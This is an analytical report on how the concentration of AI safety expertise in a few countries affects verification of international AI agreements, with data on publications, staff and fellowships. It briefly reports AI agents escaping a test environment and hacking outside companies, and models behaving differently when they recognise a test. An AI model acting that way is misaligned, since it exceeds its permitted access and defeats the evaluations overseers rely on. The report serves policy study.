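# The geographic concentration of AI safety expertise and its effect on international verification

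## What verifying an AI agreement means, and why the experts' origin matters

Verification is how the parties to an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. For decades, states have used inspectors, laboratories, satellites and seismic stations to verify limits on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear tests. Researchers, AI companies and United Nations advisers are now discussing doing the same for artificial intelligence (AI). Part of that work would require AI safety expertise, which is the skill to find, measure or reduce dangerous behaviour and capabilities in AI systems. Most people with that skill work in a few countries, especially the United States, the United Kingdom and China. An agreement would mainly bind American and Chinese developers, so many of the experts available to check compliance would come from the countries being checked.

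In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues distinguish the Prover, the state trying to show that it complies, from the Verifier, the state examining the evidence. In a mutual agreement, each state plays both roles. A Verifier can use satellites and intelligence (which arms controllers call national technical means) to learn on its own, for instance, that a rival has built a large data centre. But Harack and colleagues argue that it needs the Prover's cooperation to learn what the computers inside are doing.

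### An example: a limit on large training runs

Developers create an AI model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process text and other data for weeks or months and adjust the model's internal numbers. Engineers measure the size of a run by the total number of calculations the chips perform. Larger runs have tended to produce more capable models, so a limit on computation also roughly limits capability. The limit is imperfect because better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computation.

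Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) works through such a rule for the United States and China. The agreement prohibits any training run above a set quantity of computation unless the party declares it in advance and accepts monitoring. Each country's law requires AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips. A technical secretariat, governed jointly by the two states, receives narrowly specified reports from those records and compares them with chip inventories and other monitoring. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes a variant in which the developer notifies its government or an international body before training, and the company renting out the computers confirms that notice before granting access.

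Part of the checking is arithmetic. Total computation is the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that speed the chips reach, times the running time in seconds. Suppose the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ operations, an invented figure, and a data centre has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and reach 40 per cent of that. Ninety days of continuous work comes to about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the threshold. If the operator declared no run but electricity records suggest ninety days at full load, the secretariat has reason to ask the operator about the discrepancy.

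It has not yet established a violation, because the chips may have spent those months answering users' requests (inference) or training several smaller models. To find out, someone has to read the logs and study the traffic between chips. *AI needs trust*, a September 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can also help distinguish training from other computation. If the evidence still points to a breach, Daley's secretariat can request managed access, a visit on terms that protect the host's secrets.

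Somebody then has to judge whether a party has broken the agreement. In Daley's scheme, the parties agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how existing treaties leave the judgment to states. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear watchdog, report to a board of 35 countries, 13 of which have seats because of their advanced nuclear technology. The board can refer a case to the UN Security Council. Under the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, a commission of officials from both countries decided by consensus, so the accused party could block a finding.

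How much doubt a government will tolerate is also a political matter. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that no technical expert had derived either number.

### Alignment research, evaluation and inspection

The inspectors in the training-run example need rather little knowledge of AI safety, but they have to understand chips, data centres, electricity and computer security. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives a fair idea of the skills involved. It comes from Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification tools and so has an interest in their success. Amodo's engineers work on power analysis, ways to wipe memory verifiably, and network taps, which copy the traffic passing between machines.

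An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a protected computer network. Evaluators must know how to draw out a model's full abilities, and they must know the subject being tested well, whether it is hacking or biology. An agreement that banned the release of models with some dangerous ability would depend on these evaluators.

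Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. They study how training shapes a model's behaviour and what goes on inside it, but they cannot yet certify to a suspicious foreign government that they have succeeded. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judged that current techniques for reading the inner workings of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, are inadequate for reliable verification to other parties.

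This is why so many proposals rely on measuring computation. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) would ideally have states approve a safety case, a structured argument that a given system is safe, but they fall back on computation thresholds because AI safety is too poorly understood. The *Summary* (2026) of that work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in the United States, adds that evaluating what frontier models can do remains difficult. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also sets its training limits in computation and relies on chip tracking to enforce them.

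Which shortage of experts matters therefore depends on what an agreement regulates. Verifying a rule about chips mainly requires hardware and security engineers. The more a rule depends on judging whether a particular model is dangerous, the more its verification relies on the small community of evaluators and alignment researchers. Harack and colleagues rate even the easier kind of rule, the regulation of data-centre computation, as unverifiable if states began today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

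### Why the subject has become urgent

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. By 2 August the statement had 1,324 signatories, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

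They pointed out that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society might then need to buy time, they argued, but competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. Verification is one of those tools, because a developer that slows down wants evidence that its rivals have too.

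The worry had become concrete a week earlier, when OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development. Endorsing a slowdown is easy, but Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the industry's competing incentives could make an actual one unlikely.

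As of early December 2026, no international AI agreement has a working verification system. The closest thing in recent news is an understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The US Treasury Secretary announced it on 20 November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate binding rules, Mills (2026) reported in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*. The US government opposes global controls on AI, while the Chinese government does not object to oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are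 global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

### Four problems that concentration could cause

If states do conclude such an agreement, the concentration of experts could weaken its verification in four ways.

1. Shortage of staff: a new verification body advertises for evaluators and finds that nearly all the qualified candidates work for the companies it has to check.
2. Suspected partiality: a country with frontier laboratories of its own supplies the inspectors, and other parties fear, as the Lowy Institute article puts the worry, that they will go easy on those laboratories or use inspections to spy on rivals.
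3. Findings others cannot check: a government without evaluators receives a report that a foreign model can plan cyberattacks, and has to vote on sanctions although nobody in its service could repeat the tests.
4. Refused access: Russia halted on-site inspections under New START, the last of the START treaties, in August 2022, and the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas in June 2023.

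A verification body short of staff could fill its posts fastest by hiring Americans, but each appointment would make it look more partial. It could instead recruit from more countries and train people from scratch, though the shortage would last longer.

A country's refusal to admit inspectors counts against concentrated expertise only if there is some reason to think it would have admitted different inspectors. Wasil and colleagues report that President Putin gave Western support for Ukraine as his main reason for suspending New START. Russia and the United States both had plenty of nuclear experts, and a more varied team of inspectors would hardly have changed his mind.

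### Four senses of an expert's origin

An expert's origin can mean nationality, place of work, employer or place of training, and these often point to different countries. Christian Ryan, who signed the July statement and added a comment written "as a foreign national", works for Anthropic, an American company. If a Chinese citizen took a doctorate in Britain and now tests models in Singapore for an American firm, a census of AI safety experts could defensibly list her under any of the four countries.

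Which sense of "origin" matters depends on the objection. A state deciding whether to admit an inspector looks first at her nationality. A company worried about its trade secrets will care more about who pays her and whether she might return to a competitor. Where she works determines which country's courts and security services can put pressure on her. Training matters too, because people who learned evaluation in the same few laboratories may share methods, and therefore blind spots, even if their nationalities differ.

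A verification body can change an expert's employer by hiring her, and it can move her to its headquarters. It cannot change her nationality or where she trained, so a party that objects to either will still object after she joins.

An expert can be independent of the AI companies without being neutral between states, because the expert's country may be allied with one of them. The Lowy Institute article recommends Australia as a contributor to AI verification because the country has no frontier laboratories to favour, but concedes that Beijing is unlikely to see Australia as neutral given its alliance with the United States.

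### Does origin matter if the methods are sound?

One position is that states will not believe verifiers from the other side. Dong (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, presents the Chinese version in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Dong objects that American institutions write most of the standards by which American companies' models pass as safe, and that access to those models depends more on geopolitical alignment than on safety records. From Beijing's perspective, this system of evaluation cannot be separated from the companies' interests. Dong grants that Washington has a matching complaint, since a Chinese safety pledge that no outsider has verified offers it little reassurance. These are an advocate's claims about motive, and they do not establish that any American evaluation was wrong. The position does not depend on such errors, because a finding can be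 correct and still fail to persuade the government that has to act on it.

The opposing position is that sound methods make the checkers' origin irrelevant. A cryptographic proof is valid or invalid no matter who checks it, and a test that anyone can repeat does not depend on the first tester's good faith. Dong comes close to this view, calling for replicable tests by third parties and for cryptography that can prove to an outsider what a system did without revealing the model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board sees a similar appeal in building verification into the chips, especially where the parties cannot find an auditor they all trust.

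The second position is most persuasive for the training-run example, where the evidence consists of counts, logs and meter readings. Even then, someone has to check that the measuring equipment can be trusted. The Board says that experts from several countries would need to audit the hardware and software for secret backdoors. The estimates it collected from specialists for chip-based verification between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. A country with no experts able to join the audit would have to trust foreign engineers instead of foreign inspectors.

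The position is weaker for evaluations. Dong admits that where to set red lines and where test data comes from will stay contentious, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Two competent teams could therefore disagree in good faith about the same system. Which of the two positions is right depends on how much of a finding each party can reproduce for itself, and that depends on how many countries have people able to do it.

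## Where AI safety experts work

AI safety has no professional register, so researchers have estimated where its experts work by counting published articles, staff at organisations that specialise in safety, and papers accepted at the main AI conferences. The United States leads almost every count. The size of its lead and whether China or the United Kingdom comes second both depend heavily on who qualifies as an AI safety researcher.

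### Published articles

The widest count comes from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). Its Research Almanac searches a database of more than 280 million scholarly works for English-language articles on AI safety. The table gives its figures for 2019 to 2024. "Highly cited" means the most-cited 10% of each year's articles. The last column shows each country's safety articles as a share of all its AI articles, which ETO counts in the same way.

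| Country | Share of safety articles | Share of highly cited safety articles | Growth in safety articles, 2019–2024 | Safety articles as a share of the country's AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21% | 30% | 66% | 4.5% |
| China | 12% | 16% | 365% | 1.5% |
| Germany | 5% | 5% | 139% | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | 4% | 6% | 119% | 3.2% |
| India | 4% | 2% | 1,481% | 1.2% |
| Canada | 3% | 4% | 137% | 3.4% |

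China ranks second in AI safety research because it produces so much AI research overall. Chinese organisations contributed to about 460,000 AI articles, compared with 262,000 for American organisations. Only one in 68 of the Chinese articles concerned safety, while one in 22 of the American articles did.

The countries' shares can overlap. ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac explains that an article counts once for every country where at least one author's organisation is located, regardless of the author's nationality. A paper by one author in Texas and another in Tokyo adds one article to the American count and one to the Japanese count, and a second author in Texas would not change either count. Together, the United States and China therefore contributed to at most 33 per cent of safety articles, and to as little as 21 per cent if every Chinese article had an American co-author.

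ETO leaves out articles that have neither an English title nor an English abstract, which lowers China's count by an unknown amount. It also misses research that companies don't publish. The ten companies with the most safety articles include the German engineering company Robert Bosch, with 93, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

Bosch qualifies because ETO defines AI safety research broadly, as work to ensure that AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects in real-world use. The definition covers alignment as well as unwanted bias, explaining a system's decisions, and robustness, meaning reliable performance on hostile or unfamiliar inputs. ETO staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand, and a machine-learning classifier trained on those labels then classified articles across the database. When two people labelled the same article, they agreed 75 per cent of the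 time. In tests, about a quarter of the articles the classifier identified as safety research had not been labelled that way by staff, and it missed a fifth of those that had.

### Has the American share halved?

ETO has published three editions of these figures. The first, *The state of global AI safety research*, put the American share of safety articles at 40 per cent. The second, *Still a drop in the bucket*, put it at 30 per cent, and the latest puts it at 21 per cent. China's share was 12 per cent in all three. In the table below, the latest counts of American and Chinese articles are ETO's own. The latest total and the earlier national counts are estimates derived from the rounded shares.

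| Period covered | All safety articles | American articles | Chinese articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 30,000 | 12,000 (40%) | 3,600 (12%) |
| 2018–2023 | 45,000 | 13,500 (30%) | 5,400 (12%) |
| 2019–2024 | 56,000 | 11,829 (21%) | 6,772 (12%) |

A new definition of AI safety is an unlikely cause. The change log in ETO's *Documentation* of the underlying database lists new data sources, new classifiers for academic fields and a new method of matching authors to organisations, but no change to the AI safety definition. The change of sources in November 2023 cannot explain the first drop either, because ETO published the 40 per cent figure after that change. Semafor reported the edition containing that figure as a new study in 2024.

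Missing affiliations explain more. When the database does not show where an article's authors work, the article counts toward the world total but not toward any country. Between the first two editions, the world total grew by about 15,000 articles. The United States gained 1,500, China 1,800 and Europe 2,400, together at most 38 per cent of the increase. In the first edition, the same three had accounted for up to 71 per cent of all articles. Either the rest of the world suddenly began to write most of the new articles, or many of the new articles had no country recorded.

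The latest figures favour the second explanation, since thousands of articles probably have no country attached. The ten leading countries contributed to fewer than 32,000 of roughly 56,000 articles. Japan ranks tenth with 931, and it would take 26 more countries with that many articles each to account for the rest.

The American count itself fell by about 1,700 articles in the latest edition. It should have risen, because the period covered dropped 2018 and added 2024, when American output was almost certainly higher. But ETO replaced its method of matching organisations and updated its sources in October 2025, and some articles that used to count as American safety research evidently no longer do. ETO describes the new affiliation data as more accurate in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

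Even so, part of the decline is real. Within a single edition, China's output grew by 365 per cent and America's by 66 per cent. If both grew at a steady yearly rate, American organisations published 3.3 times as many safety articles as Chinese ones in 2019 and 1.2 times as many in 2024. ETO warns that its two most recent years may be incomplete, but this could produce a trend of that size only if American articles were much more likely to be missing than Chinese ones.

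The American share of AI research as a whole also fell, though less sharply. ETO's *The state of global AI research* put it at 18 per cent of all AI articles for 2017–2022. It is now 14 per cent, while China's has stayed at 25. The fall from 40 to 21 per cent in safety research therefore overstates the actual decline, but the American lead over China has narrowed. Nobody outside ETO can say exactly how much of the fall is real, because the raw data are under commercial licence. Until someone can, the ratio between the two countries is a better guide than either country's share, because articles without affiliations inflate the total but don't change the ratio if missing affiliations affect both countries about equally.

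### Staff at safety organisations

Counting articles gives a doctoral student's only paper on robustness about the same weight as a year of full-time work on alignment. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on an online forum, instead estimates staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time researchers count as one FTE. Its author searched for organisations that work on AI safety, partly with Google's Gemini Deep Research tool, and estimated each one's staff from its website.

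An estimated 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked in technical AI safety research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical figure had been growing by 21 per cent a year and would have reached about 730 by late 2026 at that rate.

The post does not add up the staff by country, but its list makes a rough calculation possible. Economists often measure market concentration by adding the squares of the firms' shares, and the same index works for countries. It would be 1 if every expert worked in one country and 0.1 if experts were split equally among ten.

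Take the nine largest technical organisations on the list that have a clear main office. (Apart Research, with 30 FTEs, drops out because its staff are scattered.)

- London: the UK government's AI Security Institute (50 FTEs), Google DeepMind (30) and Apollo Research (19), which tests models.
- San Francisco: Anthropic (40) and Goodfire (29), which studies the inner workings of models.
- Berkeley: METR (31), another testing organisation, the training programme MATS (20) and the research centre Constellation (18).
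- Stanford: the university's Center for AI Safety (20).

The United States has 158 of these 257 FTEs (61.5 per cent) and the United Kingdom has 99 (38.5 per cent). The index is 0.615² + 0.385², or about 0.53. All nine organisations are in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. London has more staff than any other city because the California staff are split among three cities.

Assigning a single organisation to a different country can change these figures considerably. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. If its 30 FTEs count as American, the United States has 73 per cent and the index rises to 0.61.

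### Adding academics and company staff

The nine organisations leave out most universities, and the list probably undercounts the companies. The next table adds each group in turn.

| Who counts | United States | United Kingdom | China | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nine organisations | 61% | 39% | 0% | 0.53 |
| The nine, plus the other university groups on the list | 66% | 31% | 3% | 0.54 |
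| The nine, plus 1,000 FTEs of academics worldwide | 42% | 14% | 17% | 0.24 |
| The same, with larger company teams | 45% | 16% | 15% | 0.26 |

The second row changes little, because nearly all the university groups on the list are American. The third row uses an invented but reasonable figure of 1,000 FTEs. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined a collection of safety and ethics papers in which 4,564 people, 22 per cent of all the authors, had written more than one. They would amount to 1,000 FTEs if each spent a little over a fifth of their time on the subject. The row divides those FTEs among ETO's ten leading countries in proportion to their safety articles. The index falls by more than half, and China overtakes the United Kingdom.

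The fourth row triples the listed staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Three is an arbitrary multiple, but the listed numbers look low. The post lists 30 technical FTEs at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, whereas *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) names several safety teams at Google DeepMind alone, including ones for interpretability and automated alignment research. Tripling the numbers puts the United Kingdom back ahead of China. It would probably not stay ahead if the row also included safety staff at Chinese companies, since ETO counts 162 articles from Tencent and 125 from Alibaba.

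Some of the post's readers objected to its numbers on similar grounds. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, argued that the post measured "the number of people working at AI safety organizations" and so missed many academics who do the same work without the label. This reader put the centre's own staff at about 18 FTEs, compared with the post's 10, and noticed that many Chinese groups were missing. The technical list has only one Chinese group, a Peking University team with 10 FTEs, less than 2 per cent of the total. The author accepted the point about academics and asked for the names of missing organisations.

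Another reader, who worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought the count was too high. The non-technical list includes 25 FTEs there, but perhaps only a quarter of the centre's work concerned the risks of advanced AI.

Employers use the term "AI safety" even more loosely. LinkedIn's chief executive said that AI safety vacancies had risen by 91 per cent in a year, according to InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026). The vacancies range from technical research to safety policy, and the highly paid examples include analyst and strategist jobs in online child protection. Those jobs do not prepare someone to test whether a model can plan a cyberattack.

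### Conference papers and the boundary of the field

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) applied a narrow definition of AI safety to 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model assigned each paper to a single class based on its title and abstract. To count as safety, a paper had to be mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Work on the robustness of ordinary systems went into a separate class, and work on discrimination went under ethics.

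Only 2,182 papers, about 3 per cent, passed Silva's test. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. ETO's much larger total covers many more journals and conferences, so the two totals are not directly comparable. Many of ETO's articles on bias or robustness would also fail Silva's test.

Silva uses the narrow definition to criticise it. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers, and none of the 2,182 names Black communities. Silva argues that defining safety as the prevention of catastrophe already involves deciding whose injuries count as catastrophic. Semafor reported the opposite complaint from some people in the field, who disliked that the term had expanded from threats to humanity's survival to include matters such as bias.

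How countries rank in AI safety research also depends on which subjects the definition of AI safety includes, so a broad definition does not inherently favour any one country. *Whose fairness?* (2026) found that the United States dominates research on AI bias, with 389 papers, and that the United Kingdom has published more of it than China. ETO's definition also includes bias, yet it puts China far ahead of the United Kingdom, presumably because Chinese researchers write so much more on the other topics it covers.

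Counts of conference papers also depend on whether a paper is credited only to the organisation that led it or to every organisation named on it. Company researchers often advise or co-author projects led by universities and training programmes, so crediting every organisation makes the companies look much more important.

### The rankings that survive a change of definition

The United States ranks first in safety articles, highly cited safety articles, bias research and every version of the staff calculation above, so it leads the field as a whole however safety is defined. Second place depends on the definition, with China second in publication counts and the United Kingdom second among organisations devoted to safety.

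The United States' lead in AI safety does not extend to AI research in general. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) sampled more than 10,000 researchers whose papers were accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. It found 41 per cent working in China, up from 27 per cent in 2022, and 34 per cent in the United States, down from 46 per cent. These researchers are not safety specialists, but many could learn to evaluate models faster than someone new to AI. China's small number of dedicated safety staff is therefore a poor guide to how many it could have in a few years if its government wanted them.

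In the 2025 list, the United Kingdom has more staff than the United States at organisations that specialise in evaluation. The list includes only three such organisations, the AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, which together had 69 FTEs in London and 31 in Berkeley. These figures are more than a year old and exclude evaluators employed by AI companies, since those are the companies a verification body would be checking. A body that recruited its independent evaluators from these three organisations would draw on staff in two allied countries and none in China.

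## Where the experts train and where they move

The usual route into AI safety runs through London and the San Francisco Bay Area. A newcomer earns a university degree, spends a few months on a research fellowship and then looks for a first job, often with one of the organisations that supply the fellowship's mentors. A verification body could look for evaluators outside these two places if enough people learned the work elsewhere.

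### From a degree to a fellowship

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a research fellowship based in Berkeley and London. In each cohort, about 100 established researchers supervise the projects of about 120 fellows. For summer 2026, MATS had 2,210 applicants and made roughly 120 offers, or about one for every 18 applicants. Three cohorts earlier it had 878 applicants, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about a quarter of the 2026 applicants had applied before.

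Many applicants are early in their careers. In the cohort before summer 2026, 35 per cent gave their level of education as a bachelor's degree, 36 per cent as a master's and 28 per cent as a doctorate.

For summer 2026, MATS used a language model to reject clearly unsuitable candidates and grade the rest. On the track for experimental work, research skill made up 50 per cent of the score, technical ability 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. MATS multiplied the research score by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in a field adjacent to the chosen projects, and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one. An applicant who earned 80 out of 100 in every category would therefore total 80 with directly relevant experience and 64 with experience in a distant field. About 600 candidates then applied to individual mentors, who ranked them.

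That weighting makes sense for a 12-week project, but it rewards experience that is easiest to get near the organisations already doing the research.

MATS offered its summer fellows $15,000, plus $12,000 for computing, and housing, meals and travel. Their mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, among others. Fellows worked in Berkeley, in London or remotely, depending on their mentor's preference. About half the fellows are international. Three-quarters of fellows continue for another six to twelve months, so a fellow can work with the same people for more than a year. For its autumn 2026 cohort, MATS preferred fellows to come in person and considered remote work only for exceptional candidates.

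### First jobs

MATS says that 80 per cent of its alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. More than 200 are at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the AI Security Institute, METR and RAND, an American think tank. MATS counts alumni at developers, evaluators and a government institute together, so readers cannot tell from the total how many are independent of the companies that a verification body would check.

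MATS also ran a voluntary survey of its alumni in the third quarter of 2025. Of the roughly 450 fellows it had trained, 123 replied, a little over a quarter. MATS warns that the respondents are heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. If, for example, 90 per cent of respondents had safety jobs but only half of the other fellows did, the share among all fellows would be about 61 per cent.

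The breakdown by employer is not much use either. The results table shows at least 83 per cent of respondents in every cohort working at an AI safety organisation, but the summary beneath it gives a range of 50 to 80 per cent or more. The table also places all 18 respondents from the latest cohort at a frontier AI company and 94 per cent of them at a safety organisation, so the categories must overlap.

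For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked up the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes. About 80 per cent of alumni still seemed to work in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. This agrees with MATS's figure, but Clay had no formal definition of a safety job and describes the result as directional. People who have left the field may also be less likely to list a safety fellowship on their profiles.

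The AI companies run their own fellowships. More than 40 per cent of the first group of Anthropic Fellows joined the company full-time, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*. Quantum Zeitgeist reported in *OpenAI Funds New AI Safety Program & Talent Pipeline* that OpenAI's first safety fellowship began in September 2026 and runs until February 2027.

### Why training stays near the mentors

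In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Technical organisations had plenty of promising juniors but too few senior researchers to supervise them. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so even organisations with money to spend prefer to hire people who can already work independently.

Since a bad hire would use up scarce supervision, managers rely on references from researchers they know. Letters from other academics help little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A student in Nairobi or Hanoi may write a good paper, but a manager in London cannot compare their professor's praise with anyone else's. Working for three months with a mentor the manager knows gives the student a reference the manager can trust, but most such mentors live near the existing centres. MATS provides these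 introductions, so it has an interest in this finding, though the managers had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much they rely on references.

Mentors can supervise people remotely. The non-profit Kairos runs SPAR, a part-time online programme that had 309 participants in 55 countries in autumn 2025. Remote supervision seems to work best as a first step. Clay counted 13 people who had moved directly between SPAR and MATS, and no other pair of programmes had more.

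Some large organisations told MATS that they had people free to supervise new staff but could not get approval for new posts. Interviewees also expected AI to reduce the demand for junior technical staff within two to five years. That would remove many of the jobs in which people learn to become senior researchers, so the shortage of mentors could outlast the current rush of applicants.

### Who is moving to the United States

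Nobody appears to have published migration figures for AI safety researchers. MATS reports what share of its fellows are international, but not where they live afterwards, and Clay did not break the alumni down by country. The closest substitute covers AI researchers in general.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States was 89 per cent lower than in 2017 and 80 per cent lower than a year earlier. The figures come from Zeki, a company that tracks 658,000 people who have contributed to AI research, data collections or models.

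Zeki infers moves from the career histories people post online. If someone lists a job in Bengaluru until 2024 and then one in Seattle, Zeki records a move from India to the United States. If a history stops, Zeki assumes the person has not moved. As Stanford HAI acknowledges, people often update their profiles late, so delayed reporting may explain part of the latest fall. The data cover 21 countries, excluding China and all of Africa.

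Stanford HAI describes the 80 per cent fall as a fall in arrivals, but the migration figures it prints are for net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. Net flow can fall sharply while arrivals fall only moderately. Suppose 500 researchers arrive each month and 370 leave, for a net gain of 130. If arrivals drop by 21 per cent to 396 and departures stay the same, the net gain falls by 80 per cent to 26.

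The printed figures are monthly averages for 2025, so multiplying each by 12 gives the net number of people who moved that year.

| Country | Net flow in 2025 | AI researchers in the country | Net flow as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +312 | 220,520 | +0.14% |
| United Kingdom | +62 | 34,370 | +0.18% |
| Germany | −29 | 48,520 | −0.06% |
| Canada | −85 | 31,450 | −0.27% |
| India | −203 | 50,460 | −0.40% |
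| Singapore | −31 | 6,610 | −0.47% |

The American gain was nearly 3,900 at its peak in 2022, so the decline is steep even if the headline misdescribes it. India had the largest net loss of any country in the data. It lost one Indian researcher in 250, though Singapore lost a slightly larger share of its own. ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) inferred that Indian researchers are beginning to stay at home because the United States has become less accessible. That may be true, but showing it would require separate counts of arrivals and departures, not just a net figure.

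The net flows for the 21 countries add up to a gain of four people. The total would be close to zero if Zeki counted only moves among those countries, in which case the data would leave out a Kenyan who took a job in London.

These figures suggest at most that the United States attracts fewer foreign AI researchers than it did in 2022. Safety researchers are such a tiny part of the total that their migration could follow the opposite trend. For example, a few hundred of them could be moving to Berkeley every year even if overall migration had nearly stopped.

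### Visas, pay and changes of employer

Visas influence where people train even before they choose AI safety. International applications to American colleges through the Common App, a shared application form, fell by about 10 per cent in 2025–26, according to Test Ninjas, a test-preparation site. They fell by 14 per cent from India, 17 per cent from Nigeria and 34 per cent from Ghana. These applicants are seeking first degrees, so any effect on the supply of evaluators is years away.

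*Skilled and Mobile*, published in 2021, surveyed established AI researchers and found that the United States was their most popular destination, followed by the United Kingdom. Professional opportunities were the most common reason for choosing a country, but just under half of the respondents considered immigration policy important, and about a quarter named current immigration difficulties as a deciding factor.

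AI safety has its own visa problem because grants fund some of its research. In *Can independent researchers get a sponsored visa for the US*, a Canadian alignment researcher with independent funding explained that they could move to London on a two-year visa without a regular job but would need one to stay longer. *Launching Applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship* promised desks in shared offices elsewhere to fellows whose visas were late. MATS offers immigration support for its Berkeley office.

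In September 2025 the US government introduced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled foreign workers, according to the wiki page *AI Talent Concentration*. An AI developer with billions in revenue can pay that more easily than an evaluator with 30 staff, so where the fee applies, it gives foreign researchers another reason to work for developers.

Pay also draws people in the same direction. Anthropic's fellows receive $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month, while MATS's autumn fellows receive $5,000 a month plus housing and meals. These are stipends for trainees, and comparable salaries for experienced safety researchers at developers, evaluators and government institutes are not available.

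Nor does anyone seem to track how often people move between those employers, though there are examples of moves in several directions. Marius Hobbhahn, a former MATS fellow who now mentors fellows, became chief executive of the evaluator Apollo Research, and told MATS that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without it. An earlier MATS survey found two alumni on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of building a model. Clay estimated that about 30 of the 647 fellows, or 4.5 per cent, worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams.

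MATS found that companies usually choose their own engineers to build safety measures into finished products, because the work requires familiarity with internal systems that outsiders cannot study. A government or evaluator can get this knowledge only by hiring someone from a developer.

### Cape Town and other African programmes

Ten fellows completed a three-month programme in Cape Town in April 2026, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. They studied cooperation and conflict among AI systems and people. About one applicant in 100 got a place, which made the programme far more selective than MATS. The fellows came from eight countries, including South Africa, Sudan, China, India and the United States, and many of their mentors worked at institutions in North America and Europe, including Google DeepMind.

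AI Safety South Africa's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* put the cost of each place at about $20,500. The University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) advertised $3,000 a month, accommodation and flights for fellows. The organisers wanted to train Africans, supply African universities with researchers and offer a base to foreigners who could not easily get visas elsewhere. Foreigners who come to Cape Town for that reason may well leave once they get a British or American visa.

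The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement describes the fellows' projects but not their next jobs, so it is too early to call the fellowship a source of local expertise. The case is stronger for AI Safety South Africa, which ran the fellowship. It won $134,000 from the UK's AI Security Institute to research how to evaluate AI systems, and its founder led a team of four that completed four other tasks for the institute. People in Cape Town do this evaluation work, and it continues after a fellowship ends, although it depends on British government funding.

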